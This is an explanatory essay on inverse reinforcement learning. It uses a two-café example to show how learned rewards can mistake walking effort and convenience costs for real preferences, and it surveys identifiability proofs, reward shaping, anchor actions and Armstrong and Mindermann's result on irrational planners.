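# Separating effort and convenience costs from terminal preferences in learned rewards

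## How a learned reward can mistake a cost for a preference

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that estimates what a person wants from what the person does. A program may watch someone drive, record what someone buys, or ask someone which of two answers is better. From this evidence it builds a reward function, which represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each state of the world, or to each action in a state. A robot or an AI assistant can then act to score well under that function. Engineers use these methods because a reward function is often hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can see whether these tasks were done well, but it is hard to define success in terms of a robot's sensor readings.

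Much current work concerns language models, the programs behind chat assistants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews their training as a reward-learning problem. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learned one reward for adult readers and one for children from 4,000 example answers. They used eight measured features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length.

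People's choices reflect both what they want in the end and a wish to save steps, time and attention. Someone who buys the nearest coffee may like it best, or may just not want to walk farther. If the learner's model has no term for walking distance, the learned reward will count the saved steps as a liking for that coffee. A terminal preference is what a person values for its own sake at the end of a course of action. A path cost is anything unwelcome on the way there, such as distance, time, money or effort. Path costs include effort costs, which come from physical or mental exertion, and convenience costs, which are the hassle of switching, filling in forms or checking.

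### Rewards, planners and noisy choices

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that joins the economists' and the computer scientists' versions of the subject, build it from five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s;
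- a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

The decision maker looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + ⋯.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy given a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward that would explain the actions of a demonstrator, the person or program under observation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and noted that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. The reward is identifiable if the data single out one reward function, and whether they do depends on what else the learner assumes.

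Chief among those assumptions is the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into actions. Nobody always picks the best option, so most learners assume a noisily rational planner, also called Boltzmann-rational, which picks better options more often:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b))

Here V(a) is the total value the person can expect after choosing a, and the sum is over every option b they have. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they choose the best option nearly every time.

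Researchers disagree about what the noise represents. In the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust describe, the person maximises perfectly but responds to passing tastes that the observer cannot see. If those tastes follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the formula above follows exactly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead treats the formula as a model of a person's inability to optimise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications, including one in which people must spend energy to find out which option is best, and stop before they are sure. In this third interpretation, the noise results from an effort cost. The same β covers all three interpretations, so estimating β does not show which one applies.

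Comparisons use the same rule with two options. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. The learner values each clip by summing its predicted rewards, and adjusts those predictions to match the answers. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. When the options are an AI system's outputs, the network that learns to score them is called a reward model.

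Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options. A person comparing two clips sees both options on the screen, but a person giving a demonstration chooses from all the paths he or she could have taken, and the learner has to make an assumption about what those were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong inference.

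### Two cafés

Suppose a person can buy coffee at café A, 2 blocks away, or at café B, 8 blocks away. The coffee at A is worth 5 to her and the coffee at B is worth 9. Each block she walks costs her 1.

| | Café A | Café B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the coffee | 5 | 9 |
| Distance in blocks | 2 | 8 |
| Net value if she walks (1 per block) | 3 | 1 |
| Net value if a robot fetches it (0.1 per block) | 4.8 | 8.2 |

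She goes to A. With β = 1 the noisily rational rule sends her there on about 88 mornings in 100.

A learner that knows the rule and β but has no term for walking has to explain the 88% by the coffee alone. The only gap that fits is 2 points in favour of A, when B is actually better by 4. The error of 6 is exactly the cost of the six extra blocks. Observing a thousand more mornings would not remove the error, and would make the learner more confident in the wrong number.

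A Markov decision process can avoid this mistake because its reward r(s, a) can include −1 for every step as well as 5 or 9 on arrival. Cognitive scientists who model how people interpret one another's actions routinely include both. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) defines utility as reward minus cost. It calculates physical effort from distance, barriers and terrain, and adds a second cost for social discomfort. But some designers leave effort out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) models a person guiding a robot through a task as caring about the states the robot passes through and not about the actions needed to reach them. This simplification is reasonable when the robot carries its own weight and the person guiding it does little work, but it reverses the ranking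 when someone has to walk eight blocks.

*On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (Morales, Pozanco and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite simplification by taking the goals as given and learning the costs, as a navigation tool might when it knows each driver's destination and wants to explain the route. The paper proves that a single set of costs that makes every observed route the cheapest may not exist. Suppose one driver goes from A to B via C, and another goes from A to C via B. For the first route to be the cheapest, A–C plus C–B must cost no more than A–B. For the second, A–B plus B–C must cost no more than A–C. Together these require C–B plus B–C to cost nothing, which is impossible when every road costs at least 1. Some drivers evidently want something besides arrival, or make mistakes, or have different costs. A learner that fixes the goals and adjusts only the costs will attribute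 all of this to the costs, just as the café learner mistakes the cost of the walk for a preference about coffee.

Bring in a delivery robot whose own cost is 0.1 per block. It should fetch from B, for a net 8.2 against 4.8. If it relies on the learned gap of 2 points, it goes to A and loses 3.4 on every trip. There is a subtler way to reach the same bad result. A better learner might recover all three numbers correctly, 5 and 9 for the coffee and 1 for a block, and its designers might then have the robot maximise the person's whole net value, walk included. That gives 3 against 1, and the robot again goes to A. It has the right values and is charging itself for somebody else's legs. (The switch comes at two thirds of a point per block: anyone or anything that travels more cheaply than that should go to B.)

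### Three reasons for the same short walk

So far, the person's walk to A reflects a felt cost. She knows both cafés and likes B better, but doesn't think the difference is worth walking six more blocks. An observer can still learn something about B from her choice. If A is worth 5, each block costs 1, and she chooses without error, then B is worth at most 11.

She might also go to A because of a limit on planning or attention. Perhaps she would gladly walk to B but doesn't think of it at eight in the morning. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices an expensive packet of peanuts because of its flashy wrapping and buys it without seeing a cheaper packet that holds more. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer a preference for flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.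 In the worst of their cases, the robot infers the opposite of the person's true preferences.

Planning limits can produce a similar reversal. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone who ends up at a doughnut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on one. A standard learner infers a preference for doughnuts. Their model allows for a person who sets out for the café but gives in to temptation when passing the shop, and it assigns a probability of 0.59 to the café being the preferred place. That is not much better than even, but it shows that a person can prefer the option they pick less often, and that the inferred preference depends on how the learner assumes the person plans.

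B may also have been unavailable to her, for example because it opens after her shift starts. In that case, her trip to A is no evidence of B's value, which could be 9 or 90.

These explanations overlap. Freedman and colleagues treat the unnoticed packet as though it were missing from the shelf, which is mathematically correct because in both cases the option drops out of the sum in the choice rule. Attention also takes effort, so "it never crossed her mind" can partly mean "it was not worth thinking about". The distinction still matters because the explanations predict different responses to the same change. Moving B closer alters the choice of a person who minds the walk, a reminder alters the choice of one who forgot, and neither helps if the door is locked.

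### How widely the error arises

A learner's model of the planner is misspecified if it differs from the person's actual planner, and it can differ in many ways. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans sort these errors into mistakes about a person's actions, information and long-term plans. Most of their cases are thought experiments, so they show where errors can enter but not how often they do.

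If the learner believes a person could have done something that was actually impossible, it may infer that the person strongly wanted not to do it.

A learned reward can mistake a cost for a preference when the learner is wrong about what a person knew. Suppose someone walks to a café, unaware that it has closed. A learner that assumes full knowledge cannot explain the trip by a desire for coffee, so it infers that the person wanted a walk. Similarly, if someone keeps forgetting a password, the learner may infer that they want to reset it, and so record a convenience cost as a goal. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tests the same point with a walker who starts within sight of a Chinese restaurant, goes through two more rooms until a Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese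 restaurant turns out to be closed, the route suggests a strong preference for Japanese food, with Chinese second, but if it is open, the same route suggests no clear preference.

Steinhardt and Evans come closest to the subject of effort when they discuss long-term plans. A person might spend 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly, so the mistake is almost invisible in its accuracy on past behaviour. The error appears when a shortcut becomes available and the learner predicts that the person will continue the boring task. Procrastination can mislead a learner in the other direction, because someone who puts off a tedious job can seem not to care about the result.

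Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is a smoker who would keep smoking in nearly any circumstances but may not value it. The obvious remedy in the café case is to observe what the person does when the distances change. But they argue that for the smoker, even unlimited data from varied circumstances would leave a standard IRL method with the wrong answer.

### Whose cost it is

A learner should not filter out path costs as errors. The person in the example does dislike walking, and a learner that recorded her as indifferent would be wrong about her. But her dislike is of walking herself, on a morning when she is short of time. It provides little evidence about how far a machine should travel on her behalf.

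*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a related distinction between learning what a person wants and coming to want it too. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". The paper proposes a game in which the human and the robot share the human's reward, and only the human knows what it is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this set-up, now called an assistance game. In the 2016 version, the reward depends separately on the human's action and the robot's action, so it can differ between the person walking a block and the robot travelling the same distance.

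One of their examples shows why copying the person's choice is not enough even when the reward is known. A human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot can make 50 of each, or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 and a staple 0.48. The human's best choice is two paperclips, worth 1.04 against 1.00 for one of each. The robot's best choice is the even mix, worth 50, because 90 paperclips are worth only 46.8. The human and the robot use the same values, but their best actions differ because they have different options.

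Standard planning methods usually add up the cost of every action no matter who performs it, as *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) points out. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (2021) separates out the human's share of the cost and requires that the robot's help reduce it. That requirement is a sensible minimum, but it does not settle which café the robot should use, because fetching coffee from either one spares the person the whole walk. To choose between them, the robot needs to know how much the person values each café's coffee, apart from the walk.

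How an assistant should treat a path cost therefore depends on who travels the path. A navigation app that directs the person on foot should send her to A, because the walk takes her time. The delivery robot should go to B, because it makes the trip itself. Both can use the same learned reward if it has separate terms for the coffee and the walk.

A person still bears some costs when a machine does the work. She has to wait, and she may have to answer questions or fix mistakes. If waiting costs her 0.2 for each block of the robot's trip, B still wins, by 6.6 to 4.4, but above roughly 0.57 per block, A becomes the better choice again. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), which concerns robots that practise tasks on their own, counts elapsed time, movement of the robot's joints and human interventions separately, and lets the operator choose how heavily to weight each.

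Searching can cost an AI agent far less than it costs the person it shops or searches for. In *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of such agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to use them partly because an agent's time has a lower opportunity cost than their own. An agent can search through all the options when a person could only sample a few. A shopper who buys after reading three reviews has shown how much reading she will tolerate, and an agent that learned to stop at three would be copying a limit set by her fatigue.

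A walk that looks like a cost may be part of what the person wants, a complication that Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) note in their workshop slides for the same chapter. They cite the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes, an errand he enjoyed for its own sake. If Vonnegut had been the one walking eight blocks to café B, a robot that brought the coffee to his door would have taken away the part of the morning he liked.

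## What proofs about rational demonstrators show

Proofs about rational demonstrators show that the reward is usually not identifiable, even when the learner has seen enough choices and understands how the demonstrator plans. The proofs assume that the demonstrator knows the streets, looks ahead to the end of the walk and chooses by the noisily rational rule. They also assume that the learner knows that rule, the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ, and has watched her long enough to know exactly how often she takes each action in each state.

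Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this matters more for some purposes than for others. A program that only has to copy the demonstrator can use any reward that reproduces her behaviour, but one that has to find out what she wants, like the delivery robot, needs the right reward.

### Why choices reveal only differences

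The value of an action has two parts, the reward it brings now and the value of whatever follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a)·V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of carrying on from state s′. Write π(a|s) for the probability that she takes action a in state s. With Q(s, a) as the value in the noisily rational rule, dividing one action's probability by another's cancels the sum over all her options, which leaves

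log[π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β·[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

The choice probabilities therefore determine only the gaps between action values in each state. The person in the café example goes to A on 88 mornings in 100 and to B on 12, so the gap is the logarithm of 88/12, or about 2. Net values of 3 for A and 1 for B fit these choices, and so do 103 and 101.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the learner is short by one number per state. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so each state supplies only k − 1 independent numbers. Further observation of the same behaviour cannot supply the missing numbers.

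The size of a point is also arbitrary. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, notes that a rescaled reward can be indistinguishable from the original if the noise changes to match. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. The example keeps β at 1, but only ratios, such as the points for coffee relative to the points for walking a block, have meaning outside the example.

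A demonstrator who never errs would reveal less than one who sometimes does. Someone flawless goes to A every morning whether it is better by 2 points or by 200, so the learner can infer only which option is better. Cao and colleagues therefore use noisy choice, where the frequency of the worse choice measures the gap between the options.

### The rewards that fit equally well

Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

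r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a)·h(s′) − h(s)

The demonstrator now receives γh(s′) on entering state s′ and loses h(s′) one step later, which discounting reduces to γh(s′), so the two cancel. Only the −h(s) for her current state remains, and it is the same whatever she does next. Every action value in that state therefore falls by h(s), which leaves the differences between actions, and her behaviour, unchanged. This is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof for demonstrators whose choices are noisy.

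The converse also holds for noisy choosers. If two rewards produce the same choice probabilities on the same streets with the same discount factor, they differ by some h. Kang traces this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) restates it as the starting point for its estimates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones.

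For the café walk, suppose that A and B lie in opposite directions from home and that the walk is short enough to ignore discounting. Let h be twice the number of blocks between her and home until she drinks her coffee, and 0 afterwards. Each block she walks outwards raises h by 2, which changes the reward for that block from −1 to +1. When she drinks her coffee at the café, h drops to 0, which subtracts the total added during the walk.

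| | Walking is unpleasant | Walking towards a café is pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Each block away from home | −1 | +1 |
| Each block back towards home | −1 | −3 |
| Coffee at A | 5 | 1 |
| Coffee at B | 9 | −7 |
| Whole trip to A, 2 blocks | 3 | 3 |
| Whole trip to B, 8 blocks | 1 | 1 |

In the left-hand column she dislikes walking and prefers B's coffee. In the right-hand column she enjoys the outward walk, thinks little of A's coffee and finds B's disgusting. Under both rewards she goes to A on 88 mornings in 100, so watching her for longer wouldn't tell them apart. Detours don't help either, because the h terms cancel along any route.

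A learner can explain her choices without assigning any reward to coffee or any penalty to walking. Rawat and Rust point out that the estimate r̂(s, a) = log π(a|s) always fits perfectly. It is the member of the family in which h equals the true value function V. If she never turns round once she has set off, this reward is −0.13 for setting out towards A, −2.13 for setting out towards B, and zero for everything afterwards, including the coffee. It describes her habits in the form of a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when a standard form of IRL searches among rewards of this type, it is equivalent to fitting the action frequencies directly.

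Cao and colleagues also show the problem numerically. They drew a random reward for a world of 10 states and 5 actions, computed the resulting choice probabilities with a discount factor of 0.95, and searched from six random starting points for a reward that would reproduce them. The fitted behaviour came within roughly 0.0001 of the true probabilities, but the learned rewards were wrong. The search used the exact probabilities, so sampling error did not cause the mismatch.

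*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled. The trip to B has six more steps than the trip to A. Adding 1 to the reward for each block cancels the whole effort cost of walking, so she should then go to B.

### When the streets change

Suppose the city builds a footbridge, so that the street leading on from the first corner on the way to B now ends at B's door. Crossing the bridge takes as much effort as walking one block, so B is now two blocks from home instead of eight. Three learners that predicted her old behaviour equally well now make different predictions.

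| Learned reward | Goes to B, old streets | Goes to B, with the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Each block −1, coffee 5 and 9 (the truth) | 12% | 98% |
| Each outward block +1, coffee 1 and −7 | 12% | 0.03% |
| log π | 12% | 12% |

With the second reward, the learner predicts that the shortcut will deter her, because it removes six blocks of pleasant walking but not the bad coffee. It predicts no change with the third reward.

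The mistake comes from how the learner stores the reward. It recorded +1 for "walk on from the first corner", which combines a true cost of 1 with a rise of 2 in h. Walking on from that corner now takes her to B, where h is 16, up from 2 at the corner, so the correct entry is −1 + 14 = +13. A learner that stored the shaping term by where each step starts and ends would have made that correction. Its total for the trip would be 1 + 13 − 7 = 7, which matches the true 9 − 2. Ng, Harada and Russell's proof covers that version of shaping and holds for any street layout. A reward stored by state and action still depends on the old streets. Rawat and Rust warn more generally that rewards that nobody can tell apart in one environment can imply different behaviour in another.

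Some predictions are correct whichever of the three rewards was learned. If B hands out a voucher worth 3 points and the streets stay as they were, all three rewards put B ahead by 1 point, and all three learners correctly expect her there on 73 mornings in 100. Rawat and Rust cite results from 2021 and 2026 that identify classes of predictions that are robust in this way. Predictions about shortcuts fall outside these classes because a shortcut changes where an action leads, and this is the kind of change that separates a liking from a path cost.

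### Finding the switch point

On the old streets, a single error-free choice of A shows only that B is worth at most six blocks of walking more than A. B could be better by five blocks' worth, or it could be worse than A.

Moving B gives the learner more information. If choices are noisy and each block has a constant cost c, the log odds of choosing B over A are β × (B's extra value − c × extra blocks).

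| Extra blocks to B | Net value of A | Net value of B | Log odds of B | Mornings at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | +2 | 88% |
| 0 | 3 | 7 | +4 | 98% |

She is indifferent at four extra blocks, so she values B's coffee over A's by the equivalent of four blocks of walking. The learner doesn't need to know β to work this out, since changing β makes the line steeper or flatter without moving the point where it crosses zero. It also doesn't need to see her at exactly four blocks, because any two distances determine the line.

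That ratio is enough for the delivery robot to choose B. The robot's cost per block is a tenth of hers, so its six extra blocks are equivalent to 0.6 of one of hers, while the gain from B is worth four blocks of her walking.

The calculation assumes that every block has the same effort cost. If she tires as she goes, the switch point still shows that B's extra value equals the effort cost of those four blocks, but the learner can no longer derive a cost per block that applies elsewhere. The switch point also doesn't show how much either coffee is worth to her in absolute terms. She would switch at the same distance whether the coffees were worth 5 and 9 or 105 and 109, so the learner cannot tell whether she would rather have stayed at home.

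### An action whose value is known

Economists usually supply the missing numbers by fixing the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance the anchor is replacing the engine, and the modeller supplies the cost of a new one. Kang sets out why this is enough when γ and the transition probabilities are known:

1. The log odds of each action against the anchor give the gap between their action values.
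2. The anchor's known reward and its probability give an equation that contains only the value function V. Because γ is below 1, it has exactly one solution.
3. V and the gaps give every action value, and subtracting the discounted future from each leaves the reward.

If she can also stay at home, which has a value of 0, she would go to A on 84% of mornings, go to B on 11% and stay at home on 4%. The log odds of going to A over staying at home are 3, which is A's true net value.

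If she could give up at any point on the way to A, the learner could also separate the value of the coffee from the effort of the walk. Suppose giving up is always worth 0. The log odds of carrying on are then about 3 at home, 4 at the first corner and 5 at the café door. They rise by 1 with each block she walks, so the learner can recover both the 5 points for the coffee and the penalty of 1 per block.

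That depends on the 0 being right. Giving up halfway might mean walking home again, which would cost her 1 from the first corner and 2 from the café door. She will then give up less often near the café. A learner that still scores every exit at 0 will attribute the cost of walking home to the blocks and the coffee, and conclude that a block costs 2 and A's coffee is worth 7. If it makes the same mistake on the other road, it will value B's coffee at 17. These numbers fit her behaviour exactly, but they imply that she would walk five extra blocks for B, when in fact she stops at four.

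The learner with no term for walking made the same kind of mistake, by fixing the reward for each outward block at 0.

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption far from innocuous. Both are right, because a false anchor fits the old behaviour as well as a true one, so we can't use that behaviour to tell whether the anchor is false. The best anchor for measuring effort is an action whose own effort has been measured separately.

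### Different streets or different horizons

The switch-point calculation worked because the learner saw the same person on different streets. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two demonstrators who share one reward but have different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each demonstrator's behaviour leaves one value function unknown, so with n states there are 2n unknown numbers. Comparing the demonstrators' choice probabilities gives one equation for each state and action, or n × k equations if there are k actions. If the two settings are different enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour in their set-up because it has no last step. If no reward satisfies all the equations, the two demonstrators don't share a reward or don't plan as the learner assumes.

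*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the precise meaning of "different enough" in terms of reward shaping. The method fails if one shaping function on the old streets and another on the new ones can turn the reward into the same altered reward. In the café example, suppose she moves house and both cafés are now three blocks farther away along the same road. B is still six blocks farther than A, so she still goes to A on 88 mornings in 100, and the move gives the learner no information about how much each block of walking matters to her.

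A small change in distance is nearly as bad as no change. Cao and colleagues note that the equations can have a unique solution and still magnify small errors in the estimated probabilities. Suppose the learner compares her choices at six extra blocks and at 5.9. She visits B on 11.9% of mornings at the longer distance and 13.0% at the shorter one, and telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 7,000 mornings at each distance. If the distances were six blocks and two, a few weeks would be enough.

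*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies demonstrators who share a reward across different environments. According to Rawat and Rust's summary, if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, a learned reward carries over to new settings even when it is not fully identified.

Comparing demonstrators with different planning horizons works because it separates an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to. A neighbour with the same tastes who doesn't look ahead at all (γ = 0) would weigh one block of walking against staying in, without considering the coffee. If a block is worth −1, she stays in on 58 mornings in 100. If it is worth +1, she stays in on only 16. How often she stays in therefore shows which column of the earlier table is right.

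In their simulated world, Cao and colleagues added a second set of choice probabilities, computed from the same reward with a discount factor of 0.25. The search then recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before. However, the learner knew both discount factors. When it doesn't, more rewards fit, as Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. Rawat and Rust credit that paper with showing that experts with different horizons identify both the reward and the discount factors. The paper's abstract makes a narrower claim. It offers two algorithms that find a shared reward and individual discount factors that reproduce the experts' behaviour, and it describes the range of solutions. The narrower claim is the safer reading, because reproducing behaviour is easier than identifying the reward.

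The assumption that both people share a reward is the one most likely to fail in practice. A neighbour who doesn't plan ahead may also mind walking more, and the learner would then combine two people's path costs into a single estimate.

A deadline can resolve this ambiguity by letting the learner compare one person's choices at different times. The coffee at the end of the walk affects her choice when she has an hour left before her shift, but when she has time for only one more step, only that step matters. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, prove that behaviour in the run-up to a deadline can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same throughout, the learner knows the payoff at the deadline, and her possible routes are varied enough. If her tastes also change over time, for example because hurrying makes each block worse, the ambiguity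 returns at every time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) work on that harder case in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*.

### Restricting the form of the reward

A designer can rule out some candidate rewards in advance instead of gathering more varied behaviour. From all the rewards that fit, Shehab and colleagues choose the one that changes least often over time or the one that needs the fewest features. They justify this by prior knowledge that real rewards tend to be simple. But preferring fewer features can wrongly exclude path costs. While the distances stay fixed, two coffee values explain the café choices as well as two coffee values and a cost per block, so this preference selects the reward that omits the cost of walking.

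Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018, restricts the reward to states. It trains two networks against each other. One produces behaviour, and the other tries to tell that behaviour from the demonstrator's, using a score of the form

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The design builds potential shaping into the score, in the hope that h will absorb everything specific to the old streets and leave a portable reward in g. It succeeded in an early test on a simulated four-legged ant with two legs disabled. Rawat and Rust recount that an ant trained by an earlier adversarial method, which only imitates, failed completely, while the reward from adversarial IRL let the ant develop a new crawling gait.

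According to Kang, the proof behind the method needs four conditions. The true reward must depend only on states, each action in a given state must have only one possible outcome, the states must be connected enough, and training must reach its exact end point. At that end point the score equals log π, so training the networks against each other provides no more information than a table of choice frequencies would. The split into g and h comes entirely from the other three conditions.

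The connection requirement can fail on an ordinary street grid. A demonstrator who moves one block at every step alternates between two sets of corners, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Adding c to the reward at every black corner and subtracting c/γ at every white one does not change her behavior. Cao and colleagues found that the 2018 statement of this requirement was imprecise and failed on some readings, so they replaced it with an exact one.

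For effort, the restriction to states matters most, because it rules out penalties on actions. Sometimes a reward on states can replace them. In the café walk, a learner could attach −1 to each corner the walker passes, which has the same effect as a penalty per block. But suppose the café is upstairs, and she can take the stairs or the lift to the same landing. Both actions start and end in the same place, so they have equal value under any state-only reward, and she should take each half the time. If she takes the lift nine times in ten, no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues give the general test for whether a state-only reward can explain a given pattern of behaviour, and this pattern fails it.

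A designer could fix the model by counting "on the stairs" and "in the lift" as separate places. The learner would then record her dislike of climbing as a dislike of staircases, and a robot that used the reward would avoid them on its own errands. The designer could instead let the reward depend on actions, which allows an effort cost of about 2.2 points for the climb relative to the lift. But as Kang shows, the full shaping ambiguity then returns, and the learner again needs an anchor, such as a second environment or the exit option that one study of serialized fiction uses.

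## What proofs about imperfect planners and forward-looking judgements show

The proofs about rational demonstrators assume that the learner has a correct model of the person's planner, which is how she turns her wants into actions. The learner has no such model for a real person, who may overlook café B, misjudge the distance or go to A out of habit. It has to infer both her planner and her reward from her behaviour alone.

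### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. As in the proofs about rational demonstrators, the learner already knows the environment and the person's behaviour exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

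Suppose that the person in the café example goes to A every morning. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | What a robot with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs every option correctly | Coffee 5 at A and 9 at B, each block −1 | Fetch from B |
| Lazy: never considers a café more than five blocks away | Coffee 5 at A and 9 at B, walking free | Fetch from B |
| Weighs every option correctly | Coffee 9 at A and 5 at B, walking free | Fetch from A |
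| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything at all |
| Takes the next step that scores highest | 1 for each step she actually takes, 0 for others | Keep her on her usual route |
| Takes the next step that scores lowest | −1 for each step she actually takes, 0 for others | Keep her off her usual route |

A lazy planner who loves B and a perfect planner who prefers A take the same walk, but a robot acting for them should go to a different café for each. Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the last three rows degenerate, because each pair explains the behaviour entirely through either the planner or the reward and leaves the other trivial.

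The learner can no longer measure how much a person minds walking by moving B, because it doesn't know how she plans. A person who loses 1 point per block switches to B once it is less than six blocks from home. The lazy planner, who doesn't mind walking, switches once B is within five blocks. At whole-block distances, the two can differ only at six blocks, where the person who minds walking is indifferent. Moving A as well would tell them apart. With A six blocks away and B eight, she goes to B, while the lazy planner considers neither. But a planner who ignores any café more than three blocks farther than the nearest one would match her there too. Each new layout excludes some planners and leaves others, because even her full policy, which covers every layout, fits more than one planner.

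The ambiguity can lead to high regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that if the learner assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever the robot does, its regret will be at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

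Scientists who have several theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest, and a learner could do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue as follows:

1. Every compatible pair contains the policy, because running p on R produces π. The shortest compatible pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
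2. A few extra lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the habit pair, the lines are "return π whatever the reward" and "the reward is zero".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the shortest length possible.

A similar trick reverses any reward. If we negate the reward and have the planner negate whatever it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a line or two. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who loves B's coffee from someone who hates it and reliably pursues what she hates.

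Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair a sensible observer would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible account has to specify exactly how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Nobody has yet found a simple rule for inferring what people want from what they do. If the conjecture is right, a learner that favours short programs will select a degenerate pair over the sensible one. If it is wrong, the sensible pair is at best as simple as the degenerate ones, so favouring simplicity still does not select it.

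### Objections, and what the learner has to assume

One weakness is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to languages that can express the basic operations briefly. The objection doesn't help a learner much, since whoever designs such a language must already know the correct pair.

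Other critics would count running time as well as length. A planner that looks for the highest-scoring action is slow because it has to run the person's policy once for every possible action. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the habit planner doesn't need to read its reward, so it runs as fast as the policy. They also sketch a way to speed up the other two pairs.

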